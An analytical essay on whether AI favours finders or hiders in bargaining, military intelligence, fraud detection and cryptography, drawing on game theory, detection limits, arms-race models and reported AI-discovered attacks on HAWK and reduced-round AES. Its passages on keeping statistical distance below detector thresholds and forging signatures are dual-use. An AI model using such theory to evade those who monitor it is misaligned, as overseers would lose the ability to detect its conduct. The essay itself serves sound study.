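# Whether Better Modelling or Better Concealment Wins as AI Capability Rises

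## What it would mean for modelling or concealment to win

Rivals who bargain with or threaten each other need to know things the other side would rather hide. A government deciding how hard to press its neighbour wants to know how well the neighbour's army fights and what the neighbour would go to war over. A software agent haggling over a price wants to know the lowest offer the other agent would take. Game theorists call such facts private information, meaning something one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not.

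AI systems have started to do some of this work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle among the jobs AI agents already do. As such agents grow more capable, they should get better at reading one another and at keeping others from reading them. It is not obvious which improvement matters more.

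Modelling ability is skill at inferring another agent's capabilities, intentions or next move from observation. Concealment ability is skill at preventing that inference by hiding, imitating, adding noise or acting unpredictably. The finder tries to make the inference and the hider tries to prevent it, though one agent usually does both. Finders work from signatures, the observable traces that a hidden thing leaves, such as heat, traffic, wording or behaviour. A hider can suppress its signatures, or bluff by acting as if it were stronger or more resolved than it is. Either side can also counter-model, which means predicting how the other draws its inferences and choosing its own behaviour accordingly.

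### The two views

On one view, modelling wins because a hidden thing leaves many traces. The hider has to suppress or fake all of them consistently, while a capable finder can combine traces that mean nothing on their own. Conflicts that start from misjudgement should then become rarer. According to the defence outlet War on the Rocks, Admiral Bill Owens predicted at the turn of the century that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, more cautiously expects deterrence to work better if AI lets states draw better inferences about an adversary's capabilities and intent, provided that the algorithms are reliable and the data behind them not too biased. The boldest form of the view, found in debates about superintelligence, is that two sufficiently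 rational machines would agree on how a war between them would go and would divide the stake in proportion to the expected outcome, without fighting.

The opposing view is that an AI system that reads signatures well can also forge them well. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) argued that AI may favour misdirection over the all-seeing picture that US planners had wanted for decades, and Edward Geist, whom Lonergan cites, thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine". Other sceptics start from bargaining theory. Hammond and colleagues attribute failed bargains to strategic incentives rather than lack of ability, and conclude that general advances in AI may not solve the problem by default. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) similarly argues that AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level, might fail to avoid conflict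 that they themselves consider costly. These sceptics claim less than Geist does, since their position requires only that better modelling fail to remove the incentive to hide, even if concealment does not win outright.

The military half of the argument remains open. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and others, lists hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and describes its assessment as preliminary.

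### Why rational parties would fight at all

The consequences of modelling or concealment winning depend on how misjudgement leads to conflict. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account. The puzzle it addresses is that war is destructive, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in.

Fearon illustrates the point with two parties dividing $100, who can instead pay $20 each and fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose A wins a war with probability p, and the two sides' costs, as shares of the stake, are cA and cB. Any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is then better than war for both sides. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. The result depends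 on little more than a divisible stake and leaders who do not enjoy gambling.

Misjudgement can close the range. If both parties feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon considers three explanations for such disagreement: emotion may bias leaders, analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, or the parties may hold different facts. Only the last can operate between fully rational parties, because agents with identical information should arrive at identical estimates, a point Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi.

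More capable AI agents could plausibly overcome bias and muddled analysis, so the optimists are partly right. Private information is a different obstacle, because whoever holds the missing facts has a reason to keep them secret.

Asking B what it would fight for may not help A. Fearon adds a stage to his model in which B announces this before A makes a demand. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever gets it the smallest demand, true or not, so A learns nothing and the risk of war does not change. He shows that this holds in any equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own) where A does not pick its demands at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St.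 Petersburg", and the warning, though true, had little effect in Berlin.

B can send a more convincing signal by doing something a weaker party would not want to do, such as mobilising troops. But mobilisation is often convincing because it creates a real risk of war.

Parties also hide strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the army's quality, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Japan was better at finding things out, but this did not prevent the war, because the dangerous ignorance was on the Russian side. Fearon concedes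 that nobody had yet worked out the theory for this kind of concealment, so the case is only suggestive.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100, and a war costs each side 10. B is either strong or weak, and only B knows which. A strong B wins a war 70% of the time and a weak B 30%. A thinks the two types are equally likely and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and refuses anything less. A weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20. So A has two sensible offers. Offering 60 guarantees peace and leaves A with 40. Offering 20 leaves A with 80 if B is weak; if B is strong, A expects 30 − 10 = 20 from the war that follows. The average of 80 and 20 is 50, which beats 40. A therefore offers 20, which a strong B refuses, so war comes half the time even though A knows the odds and has made no error.

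Suppose A now has a detector that identifies B's type correctly with probability a, whichever type B is. After a "weak" reading, A still offers 20. After a "strong" reading, B really is strong with probability a, so offering 20 earns A an average of 80(1 − a) + 20a, or 80 − 60a. Offering 60 still earns 40, so it is the better offer only if a is above two thirds.

A detector that is right 60% of the time is better than guessing, but it changes nothing. When its accuracy, a, is above two thirds, A offers 60 after each "strong" reading, and war breaks out only if the detector mistakes a strong B for a weak one, which happens with probability (1 − a)/2.

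| Detector accuracy | A's offer after a "strong" reading | Chance of war | A's average return | Weak B's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 20 | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| 70% | 60 | 15% | 51 | 32 |
| 90% | 60 | 5% | 57 | 24 |
| 100% | 60 | 0% | 60 | 20 |

The risk drops abruptly from 50% to about 17% when the detector's accuracy reaches two thirds. A hider who lowers that accuracy by only five points, from 70% to 65%, therefore raises the risk back to 50%.

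The last two columns are a bit odd. At 70% accuracy, A is only 1 better off than with no detector, so a detector is worth at most 1 to A. Most of the benefit goes to the weak B, which now collects 60 whenever the detector errs in its favour. A weak B therefore has good reason to look strong. But A cannot see how hard B is working on its disguise, so B always gains by working a little harder, and A, expecting this, stops trusting the reading. The weak B has then beaten the detector without gaining anything, because it gets 20 again, and a strong B is back at war.

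The threshold depends on the base rate, which is how common the hidden thing is among the cases examined, so it is not always two thirds. If only one B in five is strong, a larger share of "strong" readings are false alarms, and A needs an accuracy above eight ninths, about 89%, before it should act on one. If strength had many grades instead of two, the sudden change at the threshold would probably become gradual.

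Even a good model of this kind yields only a probability. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Better modelling could therefore make war less frequent without anyone being able to identify the wars it prevented.

### Three meanings of winning

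People who disagree about whether modelling or concealment wins are often talking about different quantities.

Detection accuracy is the easiest to measure. Experimenters report the share of correct readings, or the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random true case above a random innocent one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the figure rises, modelling has won in this sense. But such a win can mean little, since in the example a rise from 50% to 65% leaves the risk of war unchanged. A detector's score against a hider who has not yet reacted to it is also a poor guide to its score afterwards.

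By another measure, a hider may fool every new detector and still lose, if each disguise takes more resources or is less useful than the one before. Hammond and colleagues describe an example from Wang and Wellman's research on spoofing, a tactic for misleading other traders in a financial market. Spoofers could adapt to evade successively refined detectors, but their spoofing became less effective as they did so.

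What a side gives up to disguise itself directly affects the risk of war. In the example, suppose that a weak B can imitate a strong one perfectly, but doing so reduces its payoff by 20. In equilibrium, both sides now use mixed strategies, choosing at random among their actions with fixed probabilities. A weak B imitates half the time, A offers 60 to half of the opponents that look strong, and the chance of war is 25%. If imitation doesn't reduce B's payoff, the chance goes back to 50%. A cannot tell a good imitation from the real thing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the payoff B loses by imitating.

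Finally, winning can be judged by how much uncertainty remains after both sides have responded to each other. This measure bears most directly on conflict. The uncertainty can stay the same even if modelling and concealment both improve enormously. It can also fall without any improvement in detection if the hider chooses verifiable disclosure, which means revealing its private information in a form the other side can check.

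Removing all uncertainty would still not guarantee peace. Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, where the parties agree on the facts but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. If fighting over a stake worth 100 would cost each side 10, no division of the stake is safe from attack when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of victory by more than 20 percentage points. Modelling can even make matters worse, because a state that could locate all of a rival's nuclear forces might be able to destroy them in a first strike. This is why Geist thinks better deception could help nuclear deterrence hold.

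### Where evidence can come from

Nobody has yet watched two advanced AI systems try to read and mislead each other with large stakes and years to adapt. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and each kind is incomplete in its own way.

Mathematical theory covers search and hiding, encryption, bluffing, repeated play and disclosure. It is the only kind of evidence that applies to very advanced agents, because it can describe much better reasoners than any that exist. But we cannot learn from a theorem which of its assumptions those agents will satisfy.

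The history of codebreaking and counterintelligence offers examples of long, high-stakes contests between determined opponents. But these contests were among people and their organisations, and the record is biased because the best-kept secrets never reached the archives. Present-day observation of states, by satellite and from open sources, has the same bias.

Some contests between mimics and the animals they fool have run for so many generations that field biologists can see their long-run outcome, which is not possible with any human rivalry. But animals adapt mostly through natural selection, and a predator does not work out what the mimic expects it to believe.

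Controlled experiments are the evidence closest to the question. They test how well people and AI systems detect lies, run detectors against synthetic media and disguised authors, and have learning agents hide from and deceive one another. The experimenter knows the truth in each case, so accuracy can be measured exactly. But the stakes are small, many of the tests give the hider no chance to respond to the detector, and the AI systems tested are weaker than the ones the question is about.

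## Theory of how hiding and finding change as both sides grow stronger

Even a finder that reasons perfectly will make mistakes if parties with something to hide sometimes behave exactly like parties with nothing to hide. Statistics gives the minimum number of mistakes, which does not depend on the finder's intelligence.

### The limit on a single observation

Suppose a finder sees one message, or one satellite image, and has to decide whether its source is hiding something. Each possible observation has some probability of coming from an innocent source and some probability of coming from a hiding one. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of source is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, taken over all possible observations. TV is 0 if the two kinds of source behave identically and 1 if no observation could come from both.

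The best possible finder knows all these probabilities and always picks the likelier kind of source. If the two kinds are equally common, it still errs at a rate of (1 − TV)/2. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains this result for the case of telling AI-written text from human text. The finder's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hiding and innocent sources, is therefore (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.2, no algorithm can exceed 60%.

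Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived the matching limit on AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* At any threshold, the share of hiding sources a detector catches can exceed the share of innocent sources it accuses by at most TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions. This limits AUROC to at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, the form given in the survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), so a TV of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.68. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies to troop movements as well as essays. Sadasivan and colleagues expect more advanced language models to imitate people more closely, which would lower TV, though they concede that TV is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

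The same limit applies to the bargaining example above, where A should act on its detector only if the detector is right more than two thirds of the time. That requires a TV above one third. If a weak B keeps the TV between its behaviour and a strong B's below one third, no detector that is equally accurate on both types can help A.

Better modelling moves a finder towards a limit on how well it can detect, and the hider's behaviour helps to set that limit. But the finder can sometimes raise it by changing what it observes. Schnell contrasts a detector, which gets a finished text, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question in light of the last answer. A capable finder's main advantage may be asking good questions. Schnell also points out that human writing has no single distribution, since schoolchildren, lawyers and novelists all write differently,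 and a hider can likewise choose to imitate whichever innocent party it already resembles most.

### What repeated observation adds

A finder can also wait for more evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) shows that, when samples are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between two differing distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. Any difference that remains between hiding and innocent behaviour, however small, therefore becomes detectable with enough independent samples.

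Suppose some measurement follows a bell curve, and hiding something shifts its average by 0.1 standard deviations. With one observation, the best possible finder can tell whether something is hidden with 52% accuracy. With n independent observations, the accuracy is Φ(0.05√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 69% after 100 observations and 94% after 1,000.

The hider can respond by shrinking the shift. To hold the finder at 69%, it has to reduce the shift in proportion to 1/√n.

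| Observations | Accuracy if the shift stays at 0.1 | Shift that holds accuracy at 69% | That shift summed over all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.032 | 32 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.01 | 100 |

Over time, the total amount a hider can conceal grows, but the amount it can conceal on each occasion shrinks. Whether that is enough depends on what it is hiding. A state that diverts a fixed share of its uranium every month will eventually be caught, while one that needs only a single decisive act gives the finder few observations to work with.

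These figures depend heavily on the observations being independent. If the errors in any two observations have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because every satellite has the same blind spot, 1,000 observations are worth about 91 independent ones, and accuracy drops from 94% to 68%. The share of accusations that are correct also depends on the base rate of guilt. Schnell considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both guilty and innocent sources, in a population where 1% are guilty. Among 10,000 cases it flags 95 guilty ones and 495 innocent ones, so only 16% of its accusations are correct.

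Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2013) worked out the exact form of this trade-off for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender hides a message in background noise from an eavesdropper who knows the noise level exactly and has unlimited computing power. Under their square-root law, the sender can use the channel n times and get a number of bits proportional to √n to the intended receiver, while the eavesdropper can do little better than guess whether anything was sent. If the sender tries to exceed this limit, either the eavesdropper almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it.

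Over a transmission of length n, the total energy of the noise fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n, and the sender's added energy has to stay within that fluctuation to remain hidden. At very low power, the number of bits sent is proportional to the energy, so it also grows as √n, and a sender with four times as long can send only twice as much.

The law helps finders because a hider can't escape it by becoming more intelligent. But it applies only if the eavesdropper knows what normal noise looks like. If the normal level drifts, the eavesdropper may mistake a small steady increase for drift, however long it listens. Human institutions change their normal behaviour all the time, so a finder watching a government probably has a harder task than one listening to a radio channel.

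### Investment by both sides

These limits describe a finder that already gets everything it can from its observations. Most finders and hiders are far from that point and can still improve by investing more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment together. In their models of ground invasion and of cyberattacks on software flaws, this growth favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

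In software, an attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not fixed. When both sides have searched only a little, the defender has missed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Once both have searched almost everything, hardly any unfixed flaws are left for the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about software flaws can be extended to concealment, because a hider's traces work much like flaws. Suppose a secret programme leaves ten traces. The hider removes each with probability x, the finder checks each with the same probability x, and the finder succeeds by checking at least one that remains. The finder's chance of success is then 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10. As x rises, equal progress helps the finder at first and the hider later. The finder's chance is 61% when x is 10%, 94% at 50%, 61% again at 90%, and 9% at 99%.

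The hider's late recovery depends on being able to remove every trace. Suppose instead that each trace has a 5% chance of being impossible to remove, as the heat from a reactor might be. A finder that checks everything would then find a programme with ten traces 40% of the time, and one with a hundred traces 99% of the time. Advanced finders should therefore find large physical programmes more easily than small or purely digital ones.

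The invasion model gives the opposite result. An army leaves gaps in a front until it is large enough to cover the whole front. The same is true of a line of sensors across a strait, so heavy investment favours the finder here. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the hider can finish removing traces or the finder can finish covering the ground.

### Geist's case against the all-seeing finder

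Geist thinks the finder often cannot complete its task. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) addresses the fear that AI will let one nuclear power locate all of another's mobile missiles and submarines. Herbert Lin's 2025 review of the same title identifies two reasons Geist gives for doubting that more data will be enough.

A finder's data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false reports, so the finder needs a theory of which reports to discount. It cannot get that theory from the reports themselves, because any data it used to check them could be wrong too.

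The other is computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem needs as it grows. Many arrangements of forces could explain the same sensor readings. More readings rule some out, but the finder has to reconcile each reading with all the others, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than anyone can add computers to do it. Matching sightings to vehicles is a simple example. If two sensors each report 20 vehicles, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to pair the reports, yet standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly. With a third sensor, the general matching problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

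In the 2019 article from RAND, Geist and Marjory Blumenthal also argued that a hider can model its own forces from complete data, while the finder must learn about them from noisy and possibly false data. AI can then automate the deception. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes and another tries to spot them, and each improves against the other. Geist and Blumenthal expected that militaries could adapt the technique to forge the sensor signatures of important targets. They also suggested adding artificial flaws to genuine radio traffic so that the enemy never gets a clean sample. This also lowers TV, because it makes the real traffic look fake.

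Lin admires the book but qualifies the complexity argument in two ways. Hardness results describe the worst case, and the problems on a typical battlefield may be much easier. A commander also may not need the best answer, since an approximate one often takes far less computing and can come with a guaranteed limit on its error. But that guarantee fails if the designer's assumptions about the problem are wrong.

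Both points are right, but they are weaker against an active opponent. The hider can influence whether the finder faces a typical case, and can use decoys to make the problem harder, somewhat as designers of encryption look for problems that are hard to solve. Geist and Blumenthal also warned that an enemy could exploit the flaws in approximate methods. How much this matters depends on the finder's goal. An army hunting for supply depots can accept missing one in five, but a state planning to destroy all of its rival's nuclear missiles cannot, because a single surviving submarine might be enough for retaliation. Geist's argument is strongest in that nuclear case and gives much weaker support to the claim that concealment wins in general.

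### Three recent models of the race

Three recent papers model finders and hiders who both improve with AI. They reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about how each side improves.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a company that is trying to detect intruders, so the defender is the finder. He defines an arms-race ratio, which compares how much one more unit of AI investment raises the attacker's chance of a breach with how much one more unit lowers it for the defender. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Before either side has invested, it equals

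R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

Here α is the potency of the attacker's AI, δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, and s is the defender's capacity to process evidence. N is the number of attack surfaces, or separate places where an intruder could get in. The exponent ρ measures how thinly the defender's attention spreads as N grows, and γ measures how much evidence from one surface helps detection on another.

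When α, δ₀s and ρ are all 1 and N is 10, the ratio is 10 if the defender cannot connect evidence between surfaces (γ = 0), which gives the attacker a large advantage. The ratio falls to 1.8 at γ = 0.5 and to 1 at γ = 1, where the number of surfaces no longer matters. Bono concludes that connecting evidence is the decisive variable. This supports the optimists' idea that a finder wins by combining traces, but he has no data on γ or ρ, and he treats γ as given rather than as something the defender must spend resources on. If ρ were 0, so that extra surfaces did not dilute attention, the ratio would be 1 even without connected evidence.

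In Bono's model, the attacker also gains more from learning to evade defences as the defender deploys more of them, so a ratio that starts below 1 can rise above it, which is worse for finders. Bono's proof that the race has at most one interior equilibrium assumes a limit on how quickly attackers can erode the defences.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reaches a conclusion much closer to Geist's. Its model gives would-be nuclear states a hiding score and inspectors a detection score. The gap between the scores determines the chance that inspectors catch a secret weapons programme. Hiding starts at 20 and grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, at one of three speeds depending on progress in AI. Detection starts at 50 and reaches 59 after two upgrades, or 82 with a large "moonshot" programme. The table gives the expected number of undetected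 attempts over ten years. "Opportunism" means that states try up to four times as often once the hiding score is far above the detection score.

| AI scenario | Baseline | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog infer that better detection can contain moderate AI progress but not transformative progress. This follows almost directly from the numbers they chose, because faster AI speeds up hiding while the detection upgrades stay the same size in every scenario. Hiding has a ceiling of 120 and detection a ceiling of 82, so sufficiently fast progress has to leave the hider ahead. The figure of 0.40 is also close to the model's maximum without opportunism, because they assume 0.05 attempts a year and at least a 10%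 chance of detection, which caps the ten-year total at 0.45. The moonshot's near-perfect success in the limited scenario partly depends on the ten-year cut-off, because hiding would overtake detection about four months later.

The paper presents its model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and tests other parameter values. One of those results looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the transformative scenarios, but its own formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

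The hider also comes out ahead in Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. The hider is an AI agent, the baiter, that poses as a victim to make the finder, a scammer, reveal the bank accounts that receive stolen money. Each turn of the conversation gives the scammer a green, yellow or red signal. Real victims produce these with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and baiters with 20%, 50% and 30%. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.5, so the best guess from a single turn would be right 75% of the time.

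At the start, baiters obtain account details in 22.9% of their conversations. If only the scammer's detection improves, to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the figure falls to 11.7%. If the baiter's mimicry also improves, to 0.75, the figure rises to 36.7%. Satyam and colleagues describe this as both sides improving at an equal pace and conclude that the race favours the baiter, but mimicry is ahead of detection at every step after the start. They also assumed the signal probabilities instead of measuring them, though they used records of real scambaiting to calibrate some of the costs.

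The order in which the model applies improvements in detection and mimicry is less visible but matters even more. Detection pulls the signals of victims and baiters apart, and mimicry pushes the baiter's signals back towards the victim's. The reported results imply that mimicry acts last, since it still helps the baiter when detection is at its maximum. If detection and mimicry are both at 0.5, and the effect of the baiter's individual actions is left out, TV per turn falls from 0.5 to 0.375. If detection acted last, TV would rise to 0.625, and equal progress would favour the scammer.

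In practice, the order depends on who adapts last. The simulation assumes the baiter does, which is true if it can test its persona against the scammer's latest detector before using it. But the scammer adapts last if it can retrain its detector on the newest baiters before they change again.

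## Theory of encryption and codebreaking as computing power grows

In the races modelled above, a hider has to keep improving to stay hidden. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it. It seems to remove the need to keep improving, because a hider with a laptop can keep a message secret from a finder with a warehouse full of computers.

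### Why longer keys favour the hider

A key of k bits has 2^k possible values. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only use brute-force search, trying keys until one works, which takes half of them on average. Each extra bit therefore doubles the attacker's work, while the user has only one more bit to store and process.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share a key. Its shortest key has 128 bits. An attacker who tests 10^18 keys a second would need about 5.4 trillion years on average to find the right one. If the attacker's computers become 1,000 times faster, the time drops to 5.4 billion years. Adding 10 bits to the key would cancel that gain, since 2^10 is 1,024, and adding 30 bits would cancel a billionfold gain.

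If an encryption user and an attacker both get 1,000 times more computing power, the user needs only a small fraction of the increase to use a longer key. An AES user would switch to the 256-bit version. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains on his blog Cryptography Engineering that AES repeats its scrambling step 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the key size. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key therefore adds about 40% to the user's work, while multiplying a brute-force attacker's work by 2^128, or roughly 3 × 10^38.

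However, the user has to choose the key length before sending a message, and an eavesdropper can store today's messages and attack them with the computers of 2050. The calculation also assumes that brute force remains the best attack, which nobody has proved for any cipher with short keys.

### Secrecy with and without proof

One cipher, the one-time pad, does come with a proof of security. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the letters XQVKB. One key would turn them into MARCH and another into TRUCE, and every key is equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about which message the sender wrote, regardless of computing power or intelligence. In the terms of the last section, the total variation distance between the scrambled versions of any two messages of equal length is zero.

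In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no amount of computing power can break a correctly used one-time pad. He also proved that no cipher with fewer possible keys than possible messages can be as secure. The two parties must therefore share in advance a key as long as all the text they will ever send, which most people cannot do.

When a message encrypted with a 128-bit key is longer than a few dozen letters, usually only one key will decrypt it into readable text. A codebreaker with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the message from the intercepted text alone. The message stays secret only if finding the key takes more computing power than the codebreaker has.

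Such ciphers depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplication seems to be one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, all consistent with what mathematicians have proved.

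| World | What would be true | How a hider could keep messages secret |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | If a solution is easy to check, it is easy to find | Only with keys as long as the messages |
| Heuristica | Some such problems are hard, but hard cases are too rare to run into | Only with keys as long as the messages |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are common, but nobody can create one along with its solution | Only with keys as long as the messages |
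| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | With short keys agreed in advance |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | With short keys, even between strangers |

Public-key encryption lets anyone scramble a message with a published key so that only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. Online shopping depends on our living in what Russell Impagliazzo called Cryptomania, a world where secure public-key encryption is possible. More capable AI can't change whether we live in that world, but it could discover that we don't. The argument that longer keys favour concealment therefore depends on an unproven assumption, although decades of failed attacks are evidence for it.

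### Where the hider's advantage shrinks

Public-key encryption needs what Green calls a "trapdoor", a mathematical structure that lets the key's owner reverse a calculation that no one else can feasibly reverse. Attackers can exploit this structure too. For example, the public key in RSA, a system from the 1970s, contains the product of two secret primes, and the best methods for finding those primes are vastly faster than trying every possible factor.

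NIST, the US standards institute, rates a 2,048-bit RSA key as about equal to a 112-bit symmetric key, and a 3,072-bit one as equal to 128 bits. The extra 1,024 bits make the attack about 65,000 times harder. They also make decryption roughly 3.4 times slower, because the user's work grows with about the cube of the key length. Matching a 256-bit symmetric key takes 15,360 bits, which makes decryption about 420 times slower than at 2,048. Longer RSA keys still add more work for the attacker than for the user, but the trade-off is much worse than with AES. Factoring is already a practical threat to short keys. In 2020, a team factored an 829-bit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by a single processor core.

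A large quantum computer would remove RSA's advantage. With Peter Shor's 1994 method, the work of factoring grows with roughly the cube of the key length, so doubling the key length makes the attack about eight times harder and decryption about eight times slower. The same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, RSA's main successor. Symmetric ciphers would lose much less, because Lov Grover's 1996 method still needs about 2^64 steps to search 2^128 keys, and users can restore the old margin by doubling the key length.

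In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer would need 20 million noisy qubits, its basic units, to break 2,048-bit RSA in eight hours. By May 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The largest machines then had about a thousand qubits. Better methods account for the drop in qubits required, so codebreakers can gain on people concealing information without any new hardware.

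NIST published three replacement standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. (Digital signatures are unrelated to the observable traces called signatures elsewhere.) A NIST draft from November 2024 would disallow RSA after 2035. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which people have studied for less time than factoring. SLH-DSA needs only one-way scrambling functions, so it could work even in Minicrypt.

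### The attack on HAWK

AI has made the most progress on the newer problems. HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme, was competing to become an additional NIST standard and had passed two rounds of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The employee running the experiment was not a lattice expert and mostly advised on project management. One AI agent had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

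A HAWK public key describes a lattice but hides a particular set of short vectors that generate it. Those vectors are the secret key, and anyone who finds them can forge signatures. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry of the lattice would let an attacker halve HAWK's security bits, but they had no way to find the symmetry. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how Mythos found it. The attacker uses the public key to build a second lattice, with half as many dimensions, in which the symmetry appears as one of the shortest vectors. The attacker finds that vector, then uses van Gent and Pulles's method to recover a working key.

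Finding a shortest vector takes exponentially longer as the dimension rises, so a lower dimension saves an enormous amount of work.

| Version | Search dimension before | Search dimension after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a weakened version of HAWK that the designers offered as a target. *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), a report in the Russian magazine Хакер, notes that the published attack recovers a HAWK-256 key in an average of 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK-512, which was meant for real use, remains impractical to attack. The attack would require 2^108 logic gates, which would take about ten million years on a machine that computed 10^18 gates a second.

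Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The exponents in the table fall by less, between 28% and 41%, though the new figures for the two larger versions are upper bounds. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson mentions a speculative figure of 81 bits for HAWK-512 in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026).

The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys still protect against it. Breaking HAWK-1024 still takes 2^182 operations, more than the 2^150 originally claimed for HAWK-512. But HAWK's main advantage was efficiency, and doubling its parameters would have made it uncompetitive, so its designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after the announcement. The hider could have kept its secret and still lost by the second measure in the opening section, the resources that concealment requires.

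### The attack on seven-round AES

AES-128 has ten rounds of scrambling, and cryptographers routinely study versions with fewer. Mythos improved a known attack on seven rounds. The attacker stores intermediate results in a huge table and looks for matches from the other end of the cipher. One stage had required a lookup for each of the 256 possible values of an unknown byte. Mythos devised a fingerprint, named the Möbius Bridge, that doesn't depend on the byte's value, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

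That is equivalent to 8 to 10 bits of key length. The attack is still far from practical. By Green's account, it takes 2^89 cipher operations after the victim has encrypted 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can run it to check that it works. Mythos found the method about a week after it started on seven rounds, with three substantive prompts. Two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

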